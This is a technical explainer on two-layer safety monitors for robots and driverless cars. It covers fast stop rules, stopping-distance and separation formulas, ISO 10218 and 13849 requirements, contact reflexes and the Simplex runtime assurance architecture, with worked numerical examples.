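# Safety monitors for robots and driverless cars that pair fast stop rules with slow contextual caution

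## What the two layers do and the terms needed to follow them

A safety monitor for a robot or a driverless car is a component that checks the machine while it operates and slows, stops or diverts it when someone is in danger. Many designs split this work between two layers. The fast layer detects an immediate threat and reacts by a fixed rule, usually within milliseconds to tenths of a second. The slow layer works over seconds or longer. It estimates how dangerous the wider situation is and sets how careful the machine should be, often before any threat appears.

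A delivery robot in a hospital corridor needs both layers. HOSPI, a robot that has carried medicines and samples around hospitals since 2013, weighs about 170 kg and drives at up to 1 m/s, according to Panasonic's *Autonomous Mobility Robot for More Secure and Comfortable Life* (2019). If a person steps out of a doorway in front of such a robot, it has to brake at once. Outside the children's ward at visiting time, it should already have slowed down, even if the floor ahead is empty, because a child may run out of any door.

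A quick mechanism on its own handles the ward badly. A typical one joins a laser scanner to a stop rule, which is a fixed condition that makes the machine brake. Here the condition is that something has entered a zone in front of the robot. The scanner measures little besides distance, so a linen trolley and a toddler at the same range trigger the same response, and a child behind a door produces no reading. Because the rule does not depend on the ward or the time of day, the designers have to pick one top speed for the whole building, and a speed that suits the ward makes every other delivery late. Diligent Robotics, whose Moxi robots work in more than 25 US hospitals, has had a version of this problem. Its founder, Andrea Thomaz, said that the first generation "often had to move conservatively" among fast-moving people, doors and carts, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation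 shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). For robots in public space, Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025) argue in *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications* that emergency braking alone is not enough and that the control system must also assess the situation.

Mechanisms that take in more of the scene tend to respond later. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text, could pick out the ward sign and the visitors with small children. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 438 videos of household robots about to cause harm. One large model took 6.25 s on average to give a verdict, and a smaller one, which the researchers chose as a quick screener, took 3.07 s. The smaller model can accept up to ten frames a second and still answer three seconds late,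 because the rate at which a detector takes in images is separate from its delay in answering. Rizwan, in *Enhancing robot autonomy*, found the same ordering in conventional software on a medicine-delivery robot, where the safety monitor responded sooner than the high-level planner.

The slow layer can be a fixed map of speed limits instead of an AI model. In *Speed Maps*, Cosgun (2021) divided an office floor by hand into zones with limits of 1.5 m/s in corridors, 0.15 m/s in rooms and near blind corners, and 0.5 m/s elsewhere. In one trial, a bystander stood hidden around a corner. The robot using the map slowed before the turn, detected the person earlier and left more room than the same robot with a constant limit of 1.0 m/s. It also arrived sooner, in 28 s versus 29.1 s, because the map allowed a higher speed in the corridor, but the comparison covers only one route. The map sets limits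 by location and ignores the time of day, so the slow layer for the children's ward would also have to include at least the visiting times.

The slow layer sets the machine's risk posture, which consists of its maximum speed, the distance it keeps from people, the threshold that triggers the stop rule, and the actions it may take.

### Hazards, risks and two kinds of error

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Electropedia's *risk* (2013) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A heavy robot driving past a hospital ward is the same hazard at three in the morning and at visiting time, but the risk is much higher at visiting time. Driving more slowly reduces both the probability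 and the severity of harm, because the robot needs less room to stop and hits less hard if it fails to stop. A 170 kg robot carries 85 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and about 21 joules at 0.5 m/s.

A system is in a safe state when no condition can occur that might lead to intolerable risk, according to a note in Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry written for electrical storage systems. For a wheeled robot this usually means standing still. IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces an ISO definition, covers two exceptions. Some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process. For example, a walking robot falls over if it cuts its motors. A state that is safe for one function can also raise the danger for another, as when the corridor robot halts across a ward door and blocks a patient's bed.

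Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) draw a related distinction between two kinds of safety in the mathematical proofs of *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. Under "passive safety", the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens, so something else must have run into it. They point out that this still permits a robot to stop where a collision has become unavoidable. Their stricter "passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave moving obstacles enough room to avoid hitting it.

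A runtime monitor checks for dangerous conditions by comparing the system with a safety condition during operation, unlike a test or a proof, which is done before release. *Safety and Reliability for Autonomous Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Rizwan, 2025), for instance, describes a language in which engineers write safety rules. Rizwan generated monitors from the rules and tried them on an industrial robot platform with people nearby, on hazardous terrain and during unstable contact. Which checks belong in which layer depends mostly on how much computation they need. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes that checks running at the frequency of the control loop must need little computation and be fixed beforehand, while a slow model's judgements can come later wherever the fast layer can compensate for the delay.

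A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false stop is a protective action when there was no threat. A missed threat is a real threat that the monitor did not respond to in time, so a correct verdict after the impact still counts as a miss. Detectors that make few errors of one kind often make many of the other. In tests by Pu and colleagues, the model InternVL3.5-8B missed only 8.7% of the hazards, but in 53.9% of the videos it raised the alarm before the robot had visibly started towards the danger. Qwen3-VL-4B raised such early alarms in 10.7% of the videos and missed 55.5% of the hazards. Every video in the benchmark contains a hazard, so early alarms are only a proxy for the false stops a robot would make during hours of harmless driving.

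A false stop wastes time, and the halted machine can endanger someone in another way. The IADC Lexicon entry advises that the limit on spurious trips, the process industry's name for false stops, should account for that added risk.

### Stopping distance

School mechanics shows how much a delay matters. Between the appearance of a threat and standstill, a vehicle covers

d = v t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the latency and a the deceleration. Latency here means the time from the appearance of the threat to the start of the physical response. During that time the vehicle continues at full speed and covers v t. Braking then lasts v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second term. Readers who compare published figures should check where the measurement starts: the standards body ASTM (2017) defines stopping distance as the distance a vehicle needs after it has detected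 the obstruction, so any delay before detection comes on top.

If the corridor robot moves at v = 1 m/s and brakes at a = 1 m/s² (a round figure for illustration), it travels 0.5 m while braking. A latency of 0.1 s adds 0.1 m, for a total of 0.6 m. A latency of 3 s adds 3 m, for a total of 3.5 m, almost six times as far. The 0.1 s figure comes from *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a study of a robot arm working near people. It is the time the arm took to react to a stop command, excluding any earlier sensor delay. The 3 s figure is roughly the delay of the quick screener in HomeSafe-Bench.

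| Latency | Distance at 1.0 m/s | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 0.60 m | 0.18 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.00 m | 0.38 m |
| 1 s | 1.50 m | 0.63 m |
| 3 s | 3.50 m | 1.63 m |

Suppose a child steps out 0.4 m ahead of the robot and stands still. At 1 m/s, even with a latency of 0.1 s, the robot needs 0.6 m to stop, so it hits the child at about 0.6 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the same stop rule halts it about 22 cm short of the child. If the only detector took 3 s, even the slower robot would reach the child after 0.8 s, before it began to brake. This example shows why a monitor would use two layers. The slow layer can take seconds over its estimate as long as it lowers the speed before the threat appears. The fast layer can then stop the robot without any information about the ward, as long as the current speed leaves enough room.

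At 1 m/s, cutting the detector's latency from 3 s to 0.1 s shortens the stopping distance by 2.9 m, whereas doubling the deceleration shortens it by only 0.25 m. Relay Robotics, a maker of hospital delivery robots, advertises a response within milliseconds to a child who jumps into the robot's path, but on the figures used here, even a robot with no latency would roll half a metre before stopping.

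People also keep walking while a machine brakes. *Safe physical HRI* assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, so a person covers 0.85 m in the 0.53 s that the arm needs to react and stop. With a latency of 0.1 s, the corridor robot needs 1.1 s to stop from 1 m/s. Someone walking towards it at the same speed as in the paper covers 1.76 m in that time, so the two must start about 2.4 m apart to avoid a collision. With a latency of 3 s they must start 9.9 m apart, and a busy corridor is unlikely to have that much clear floor.

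The formula also works in reverse, to find the highest speed that a given view allows. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which builds on the Simplex architecture of a complex controller with a simpler one in reserve, starts from the range within which the sensors always detect an obstacle. Computing delay uses up part of that range, and the stopping distance has to fit into what remains. The speeds and distances that meet this condition make up the safety envelope, the set of states in which the machine may operate. Solving for speed gives

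v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If the corridor robot can see only 1 m past a corner, it can travel at up to 1.3 m/s with a latency of 0.1 s, enough to keep its full speed, but only 0.3 m/s with a latency of 3 s. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if its controller respects bounds like these, which account for reaction delay. The proof holds for a real robot as long as it behaves as the model assumes.

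### Where the design and its names come from

In the mid-1980s most researchers built mobile robots as a chain in which sensing produced a model of the world, a planner produced a plan from the model, and an execution system followed the plan. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that planning was slow enough for the world to change in the meantime and spoil the plan. Rodney Brooks of MIT instead stacked complete control systems on top of one another. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the lowest layer only avoids contact. A module named Collide halts the robot when sonar shows an object dead ahead, and another, Runaway, moves it away from whatever comes near. Higher layers wander and explore, and if they produce nothing in time, the lower ones keep working. The robot ran for some hours without a collision, although Brooks conceded that the moving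 obstacles had deliberately moved slowly. A robot that reacts without memory can also drive into a wall when a sonar pulse glances off the wall and returns no echo. Gat describes the remedy that at least three groups reached more or less independently: a fast controller, a slow deliberator for planning, and a sequencer between them that selects the controller's current behaviour.

Machine builders had used stop rules for much longer. Automatic guided vehicles date from 1953, and they first detected obstacles with a collapsible bumper that triggered a stop on contact. The discipline of functional safety grew out of industrial practice. Schneider Electric, quoting the standard IEC 61508, describes it as the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The standard's vocabulary first appeared in 1998, and IEC (2010) revised it. A companion standard, IEC 62061,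 covers machinery. The "thinking fast and slow" label came from psychology. Stanovich and West introduced the names System 1 for quick, intuitive thought and System 2 for slow deliberation, and Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book made them popular (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) applied the pair to robots, and *System Switch* (2026) calls it "a design template for agents". Researchers have also applied the label to safety monitors, including the Reflex-Plan system (Rizwan, Reichenbach and Krueger, 2025). A related analogy compares the two layers to fear and anxiety in animals.

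The label is an analogy and does not guarantee that a robot will stop in time. Psychologists also dispute the original distinction. Keren and Schul objected that speed, effort and consciousness do not always go together as the two-system picture requires, since a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. In robotics, "fast" can mean anything from milliseconds to seconds. The humanoid robot's reflex in *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches the motors within 10 ms of contact. The "fast brain" of *DynaHarness* (2026) makes a decision twice a second, and the screener that Pu and colleagues call FastBrain takes three seconds. At 1 m/s, the corridor robot would travel 1 cm, up to 50 cm and about 3 m respectively before it began to brake.

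## How a fast stop rule works, from detection to standstill

A stop rule works through a chain of devices, each of which adds some delay. A sensor takes a reading, a threshold test checks whether the reading counts as an intrusion, a safety controller issues a stop command if it does, and brakes or motors bring the machine to rest. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the delays for a humanoid robot that moves small cubes around a cell of 3 m by 1.5 m. Conveyors close off most of the cell, and a light curtain (a row of parallel light beams between two posts) guards the open side.

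| Link | What happens | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor and threshold | The light curtain registers a broken beam | 11 ms |
| Input | A module filters the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety logic | The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Transmission | The stop message crosses a wireless link | 30–39 ms |
| Reception | The robot's computer accepts the message | 5–20 ms |
| Braking to standstill | The robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms |

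The threshold test for a light curtain is trivial because it only checks whether each beam arrives. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam and compares it with the boundary of a protective field that an engineer has drawn around the machine. Dust can produce a single short reading, so engineers often require two or more scans in a row to detect an intrusion before the machine stops. This reduces false stops but adds latency. If one scan takes 40 ms, each extra scan adds 40 ms.

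The safety controller is an industrial computer that also checks itself for faults. After ordering a stop, it keeps the robot stopped until someone clears the intrusion and acknowledges it by hand. Messages to the robot travel over ordinary wireless equipment, so both ends number them, add checksums and run a watchdog timer. If no valid message arrives within the watchdog time, which is at most 192 ms in this system, the robot stops automatically. Ding and colleagues interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time.

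The electronic links take 65 to 120 ms in total, so the mechanical stop takes most of the time. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 s. That figure assumes the usual wireless delay, and with the full watchdog time it would be nearly 1.3 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in 1.1 s, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. A curtain twice as fast would shorten that distance by less than a centimetre. Once the electronics respond within a tenth of a second, better brakes or a lower speed help far more than a faster sensor.

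### Speed and separation monitoring

A light curtain stops the robot whenever someone crosses a line, even if the robot is at the far end of its cell. Speed and separation monitoring ties the response to the distance between the two. It slows or stops the robot so that a person cannot reach it while it is still moving dangerously. The smallest distance it permits is the protective separation distance:

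S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stands still. At a constant walking speed it equals v_h (T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, T_r the system's reaction time and T_s the robot's stopping time.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers during the reaction time, v_r T_r, where v_r is its speed towards the person.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
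- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or another part of the body can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

If nothing measures the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) writes the first three terms as integrals of speed over time, so they also cover people and robots that speed up or slow down.

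Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that approaches at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and needs another 0.3 s to stop. The person covers S_h = 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot covers S_r = 0.10 m before it starts to brake and, if it brakes steadily, S_s = 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m afterwards. These terms add up to 0.89 m. The other three terms, C and the two uncertainties, depend on the equipment. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes C = 0.08 m for a sensor fine enough to detect a hand, and 0.02 m for each uncertainty. With those values, S is 1.01 m.

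The person's walking accounts for nearly two thirds of that distance. Slowing the robot still helps, because it then stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. At a robot speed of 0.5 m/s and the same deceleration, S falls to 0.61 m.

The result is only as accurate as the values used to calculate it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* sets the person's speed at 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. At the default of 1.6 m/s, S_h would double from 0.18 m to 0.37 m. *Safe physical HRI* uses half the robot's top speed to allow for its slowing down. That is reasonable for the braking term, but the robot has not begun to slow down during the reaction time. In the example above, using half speed for that period would reduce S_r by 5 cm. *Proximity Perception* calculates only 0.236 m, before adding C and Z_d, for an arm with a speed limit of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 100 ms and a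 stopping distance of 50 mm. An arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s in 100 ms travels 250 mm, so those three values cannot all describe the same stop.

The values also drift as a machine ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors as causes, and gives the example of a robot that needed about 1.90 m of clearance when its settings were chosen. Later, its reaction time is 60 ms longer, its braking has weakened to 1.2 m/s², and its sensing uncertainty has grown by 0.10 m, so it needs 2.86 m. The weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. A monitor that still uses the old figure would accept a person at 2.0 m, which is 0.86 m too close.

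### From a distance to a speed limit

Solved for the robot's speed, the formula gives the fastest permissible approach at each distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, write the classical version as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a T_r − v_h

where d is the current distance, a the robot's deceleration, and C a single margin for all the uncertainties. They set v_h = 1.6 m/s, a = 2.5 m/s², T_r = 0.15 s and C = 0.25 m. The robot may then approach at 1.4 m/s when the person is 2 m away and at 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away. At 0.49 m it has to stand still.

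*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler rule, used in cells where a horizontal laser scanner monitors a protective field and a warning field around it. The robot moves at full speed while the warning field is clear. Once someone enters the warning field, the permitted speed decreases linearly as they approach the protective field, reaching zero at its edge.

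Either rule can greatly reduce the amount of work a robot completes. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 s of an arm moving parts beside a recorded person. Under the classical speed limit, the arm ran at 15% of its planned speed on average and completed 41 rounds. With one of their own controllers, it completed 994. That controller uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the closest approach during braking, and it may leave the planned path. Its detours were large and could take the arm into fixed equipment. A version that limited the detours cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm. The recorded person could not react to the robot, so the simulation did not test how people would behave next to an arm that swerves.

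Other layouts lose much less. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), each link of the arm has its own spherical stop zone, which the monitor recalculates every 0.1 s. The faster the arm moves, the larger the spheres. Production took 11% longer than with no safety interventions. The loss in any one cell depends heavily on how often people come near, but other machines may cause part of it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that automated vehicles and other robots also enter such workspaces. A rule that cannot tell them from people slows the robot down for all of them.

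### The formula's place in the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the formula in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) incorporated most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for industrial robot installations. Clause 5.14.5 now covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L covers the separation distance. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents and report that the original formulas moved into this annex. Annex L is normative, so anyone who uses this method and claims to follow the standard has to comply with the annex.

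ISO's catalogue (2016) still lists the older document, ISO/TS 15066, as current, with a revision due. European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition.

ISO 10218-2 covers workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes medical robots, service robots within the public's reach, and the driving of mobile platforms, so it does not apply to a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. The physics of stopping is the same there, and the specification's safety principles can be useful for other kinds of robots, according to ISO's catalogue entry.

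### Time to collision

Automatic braking in cars often uses time instead of distance. The time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a stationary pedestrian 20 m away has a time to collision of 1.4 s. The stop rule fires when the time to collision drops below a threshold.

The threshold has to rise with speed. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed shows that a car can stop in front of a stationary obstacle if it triggers at

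t + v/(2a)

seconds before impact or earlier, where t is the latency. With a latency of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², that is 1.07 s at 50 km/h and 1.94 s at 100 km/h. A car that used the 1.07 s threshold at 100 km/h would still be doing about 71 km/h when it hit the obstacle.

Raising the threshold produces more false stops, because a driver can often steer around an obstacle after it has become too late to brake. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 s at any forward speed. At 100 km/h, a trigger at 1.94 s would therefore fire about a second before some drivers would have swerved. Designers have to choose between braking too late to prevent some crashes and braking when the driver would have avoided the obstacle anyway.

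The simple ratio also ignores acceleration. A car following 2 m behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision until the car in front brakes. A rule for following traffic therefore also needs a minimum gap or an estimate of how hard the car in front may brake.

### Limits on contact force

A robot can't keep its distance from a person who hands it parts. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit. The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part against something, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. Hartmann and colleagues note that Annex M of ISO 10218-2 lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. The annex is informative rather than mandatory, but the main text refers to it, and installers now have to measure contact forces and pressures.

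*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The method treats the region of the body as a spring with stiffness k. A spring under the maximum force F_max stores the energy

E_max = F_max²/(2k)

and the collision must not transfer more than that. The energy available depends on the effective mass of the robot, m_r, and of the body region, m_h. They combine into μ = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h), and the highest permissible speed is

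v_max = F_max/√(μk)

If F_max = 200 N, k = 25,000 N/m and m_h = 40 kg (round numbers for illustration, not the standard's limits), an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may move at 0.45 m/s, while a 170 kg hospital robot may move at only 0.22 m/s. The method suits light arms, and Hartmann and colleagues expect that distance monitoring or plain separation will often remain better for jobs that need higher speeds.

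### Sub-millisecond reflexes after contact

A robot arm can detect a collision without any sensor on its surface. Its controller calculates the torque each joint should need for the current movement and compares it with the measured torque. If the two differ, something outside the arm must be the cause. The controller can also use the differences at all the joints to estimate the force at the hand.

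*Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) describes a set of reflexes built on this kind of detection. ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework, normally has to stop one control program before it starts another, and the switch took about 210 ms on the test arm. A robot that needs a different program to give way after a collision would keep pressing against whatever it hit during the switch. To avoid this delay, Škerlj and Haddadin load all the programs and reserve their memory in advance, so the controller can switch by changing only a pointer, the entry in memory that identifies the active program.

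The control loop runs every millisecond and checks the position, speed and external torque of every joint, and the estimated force and twisting moment at the hand. The system has four states. It stays in the normal state until a value crosses its threshold, then enters the reflex state and carries out a preselected reaction. Next, it waits for permission to recover, which a person can give by pushing the arm with more than 10 N. In the recovery state, the arm prepares to resume its task.

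Engineers can choose among five reflexes:

- Stop holds the joint positions at the moment of detection.
- Admittance lets the arm yield in the direction of the push.
- Joint retraction moves the joints so as to relieve the measured torques, with a displacement of about 5 cm.
- Cartesian retraction withdraws the hand by 9 cm and keeps its orientation, so that it does not tip what it is holding.
- Zero-G cancels only the arm's own weight, which leaves it limp enough for a trapped person to push it away.

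Škerlj and Haddadin tested the system on a Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm common in research laboratories. Over 100 switches, the new controller took 0.01 ms on average and always less than 0.1 ms. An earlier version had needed 1.8 ms. They then drove each joint towards its mechanical limit ten times at up to 75% of full speed, with the stop reflex set to fire 0.2 radians before the limit. The joints needed 0.082 radians on average to stop, and none reached the limit. Tests in which joints exceeded their speed thresholds gave a similar average, with more variation.

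In 30 collision tests, the arm hit a rigid surface at 0.09 to 0.26 m/s. The zero-G reflex fired at 15 N, and the force took an average of 122 ms to subside. That time matters most to a person under the arm, and it is about 12,000 times the average switching time. The peak force was well above 15 N. It depends on the arm's speed and inertia in the first 10 to 20 ms of impact, and no feedback controller can reduce it. The reflex shortens the squeezing that follows, but the robot must already be moving slowly at contact to soften the initial impact.

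Škerlj and Haddadin also compared the controllers in a table-cleaning task, with ten runs each. The new controller took 14.09 s instead of 14.58 s and cut the peak jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from 499 to 155 m/s³. The collision and limit tests used only two of the five reflexes, and the measured collisions were with a surface rather than a person. The arm's built-in safety stop stayed in place as a backup, and the reflexes are meant to keep the arm from reaching the thresholds that trigger it.

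### What reliability standards require

A stop rule can pass every test and still fail years later because a switch has welded shut or a cable has broken. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by how rarely they may have a dangerous failure, meaning one that would prevent the function from acting when needed. The grades, called performance levels, run from PL a to PL e. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and PL e fewer than one per ten million.

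Ding and colleagues list four inputs to the calculation. The first is the category, which describes the structure of the system, including whether a second channel can take over if one fails. The second is the estimated average time until a channel fails dangerously. The third is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. The fourth is a score for protection against common causes of failure, such as a voltage surge that destroys both channels at once.

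A Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use as a reference shows how these inputs work together. Either of two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) can cut power to the machine, so the stop still works if one welds shut. The controller monitors both to detect such faults, and the diagnostics catch at least 99% of dangerous failures. The whole chain has a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 136 million hours, which meets PL e. The humanoid has no such figure because it needs power and a working balance program to stay standing, and nobody has established how often that program fails.

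The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires PL d for most industrial robots, as Hartmann and colleagues report. PL b is enough for small robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. The old edition also required a two-channel structure, Category 3. This structure is no longer mandatory if the calculated failure rate is low enough, according to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA.

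Such calculations suit short rules better than learned models. An engineer can list how a light curtain, a comparison and two switches may fail, look up failure rates for the parts, and add a check for each fault. A learned model that looks for people in camera images can miss someone even when every component works perfectly. A second computer running the same model would probably miss the same person, so comparing the two outputs would offer little protection. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely. The monitor might reduce the risk, but it produces a probability, while certification requires a failure rate and diagnostic coverage.

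Testing can fill this gap only slowly. If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. Supporting PL d this way would take 3 million hours, or 125 days of continuous work by a thousand robots. The test conditions would have to resemble later use, and retraining the model could invalidate the results.

Cameras and learned models may still become acceptable for stop rules. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that a technology that once failed safety requirements may meet them some years later. Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems that track people in real time, which a 2022 technical specification made possible. Researchers have also used deep learning to locate people and raise a robot's speed when everyone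 is far enough away, as in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. If the model missed a person, the robot could move too fast, so the model needs the same proof of safety as a stop rule's sensor.

### What a distance threshold misses

The separation formula covers only people the sensor has detected, so it doesn't account for someone still hidden behind a cabinet. In the worked example, the robot needs 1.01 m of separation. If the hidden person steps out 0.5 m away, the robot must already be moving at 0.35 m/s or less to stop in time.

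Sensors have blind spots even in an open room. A horizontal laser scanner scans one thin slice of space, so a scanner at shin height detects a person's legs but not the arms of someone leaning over the robot. The intrusion distance C allows for some of this reaching, if the installer has estimated it correctly. The assumed walking speed can be wrong too. A child running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s the robot in the example needs to react and stop, almost twice the distance the formula allows for.

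Distance is the wrong quantity to measure for some hazards. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 events involving humanoid robots from research papers, industrial reports and online videos. In 18 of them the danger was a robot falling onto a person, and in 11 it was a dropped object or tool. Another eight involved unstable loads that a person and a robot were carrying together, which requires them to be close. Because the collection depends on what people published or filmed, these counts do not measure how common each kind of accident is.

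The warning signs in these events were often a slipping foot, a swaying torso or a loosening grip. In about 73% of the accidents, at least two such signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 s. That would leave a fast monitor time to act, but the monitor would have to track the robot's balance and grip as well as its distance to people. Six of the 126 events were mishaps while the robot was stopping or restarting, and their typical precursors included a late stop and an overshoot on restart.

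## How a monitor decides when to take control

The stop rules described so far compare a measurement with a threshold. A vehicle that runs on complex software needs a broader test, because one threshold can't catch every way the software can fail. While the software drives, a runtime monitor can check many times a second whether a simpler controller could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over. The monitor switches to the simpler controller shortly before it would be too late for that controller to keep the vehicle safe.

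Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois pioneered it, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026). The main controller normally runs the machine and may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The backup controller, which engineers can verify, can do much less, perhaps only brake. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches between the two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

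The decision module must identify which states the backup controller can handle. A state includes the machine's position, its speed and anything else that affects where it can go next. A state is admissible if it currently breaks no safety constraint. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a recoverable state as an admissible one from which the backup controller can keep every future state admissible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but not recoverable because no brakes could stop it in time.

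The monitor should switch to the backup controller before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe, leaving only enough margin for delays. Using the backup all the time would also be safe, but the machine would get little done. The switching point depends on the backup controller and the physics of the machine, so engineers can retrain or replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof.

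### The edge for a car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a wall at distance d, and its backup controller brakes at a. If the brakes respond instantly, the state is recoverable when

d ≥ v²/(2a)

A car moving at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so the monitor must take control at least 10 m from the wall. If the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, the car travels 2 m before it starts to slow, and the monitor must take control at least 12 m away. If it still switched at 10 m, the car would hit the wall at 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h.

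Even 12 m is optimistic, because a faulty main controller may do worse than hold its speed. Suppose it accelerates towards the wall at a_m until the brakes respond. The condition becomes

d ≥ v t + ½ a_m t² + (v + a_m t)²/(2a)

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. With a_m = 3 m/s², the edge lies at 13.3 m. If the monitor checks the state only every 0.1 s, the car can cross the edge just after a check, which raises t to 0.3 s and moves the edge to 15.0 m.

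| Allowance in the switch | Edge at 5 m/s | Edge at 10 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 m | 10.0 m |
| 0.2 s delay at constant speed | 3.5 m | 12.0 m |
| 0.2 s delay while accelerating | 4.2 m | 13.3 m |
| 0.3 s delay while accelerating | 5.1 m | 15.0 m |

The allowances increase the distance by half at 10 m/s and double it at 5 m/s. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut for machines with more complicated physics. Engineers multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the length of a time step, then move the edge of the safe region inward by that amount.

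### Reachability analysis

There is no one-line formula for when a monitor should take control of a car that steers among other vehicles. Reachability analysis computes every state a machine could get into, given any disturbances and measurement errors within stated bounds, whereas a simulation follows one possible future at a time.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, one version of the method, finds the largest possible set of recoverable states before the machine is in use. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* that it needs a model engineers can trust everywhere, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid values per variable, the car at the wall, which has two variables, needs 10,000 grid points, while an aircraft model with 16 variables would need 10³².

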